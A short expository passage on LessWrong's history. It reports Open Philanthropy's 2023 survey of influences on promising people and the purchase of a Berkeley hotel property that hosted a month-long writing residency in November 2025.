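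Open Philanthropy repeated its survey of promising people in 2023, with about 350 respondents. When asked to pick the four influences that had mattered most to them, about 40 chose LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's own writing, compared with 125 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and 90 for university groups. But Open Philanthropy had estimated from its 2020 survey that the rebuilt site cost about half as much as 80,000 Hours per unit of impact. Eli Rose, who worked on the surveys, warned that they were poor at detecting harm, and that some people might think the same discussions would have gone better on another site.

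Once LessWrong was busy again, the writers Habryka's team interviewed said more and more often that they needed collaborators and detailed feedback. The team doubted that further improvements to the website would supply either. It bought a hotel property in Berkeley for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and opened it for conferences and visiting researchers. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to stay there and publish something every day. They wrote more than a quarter of that month's posts on LessWrong.
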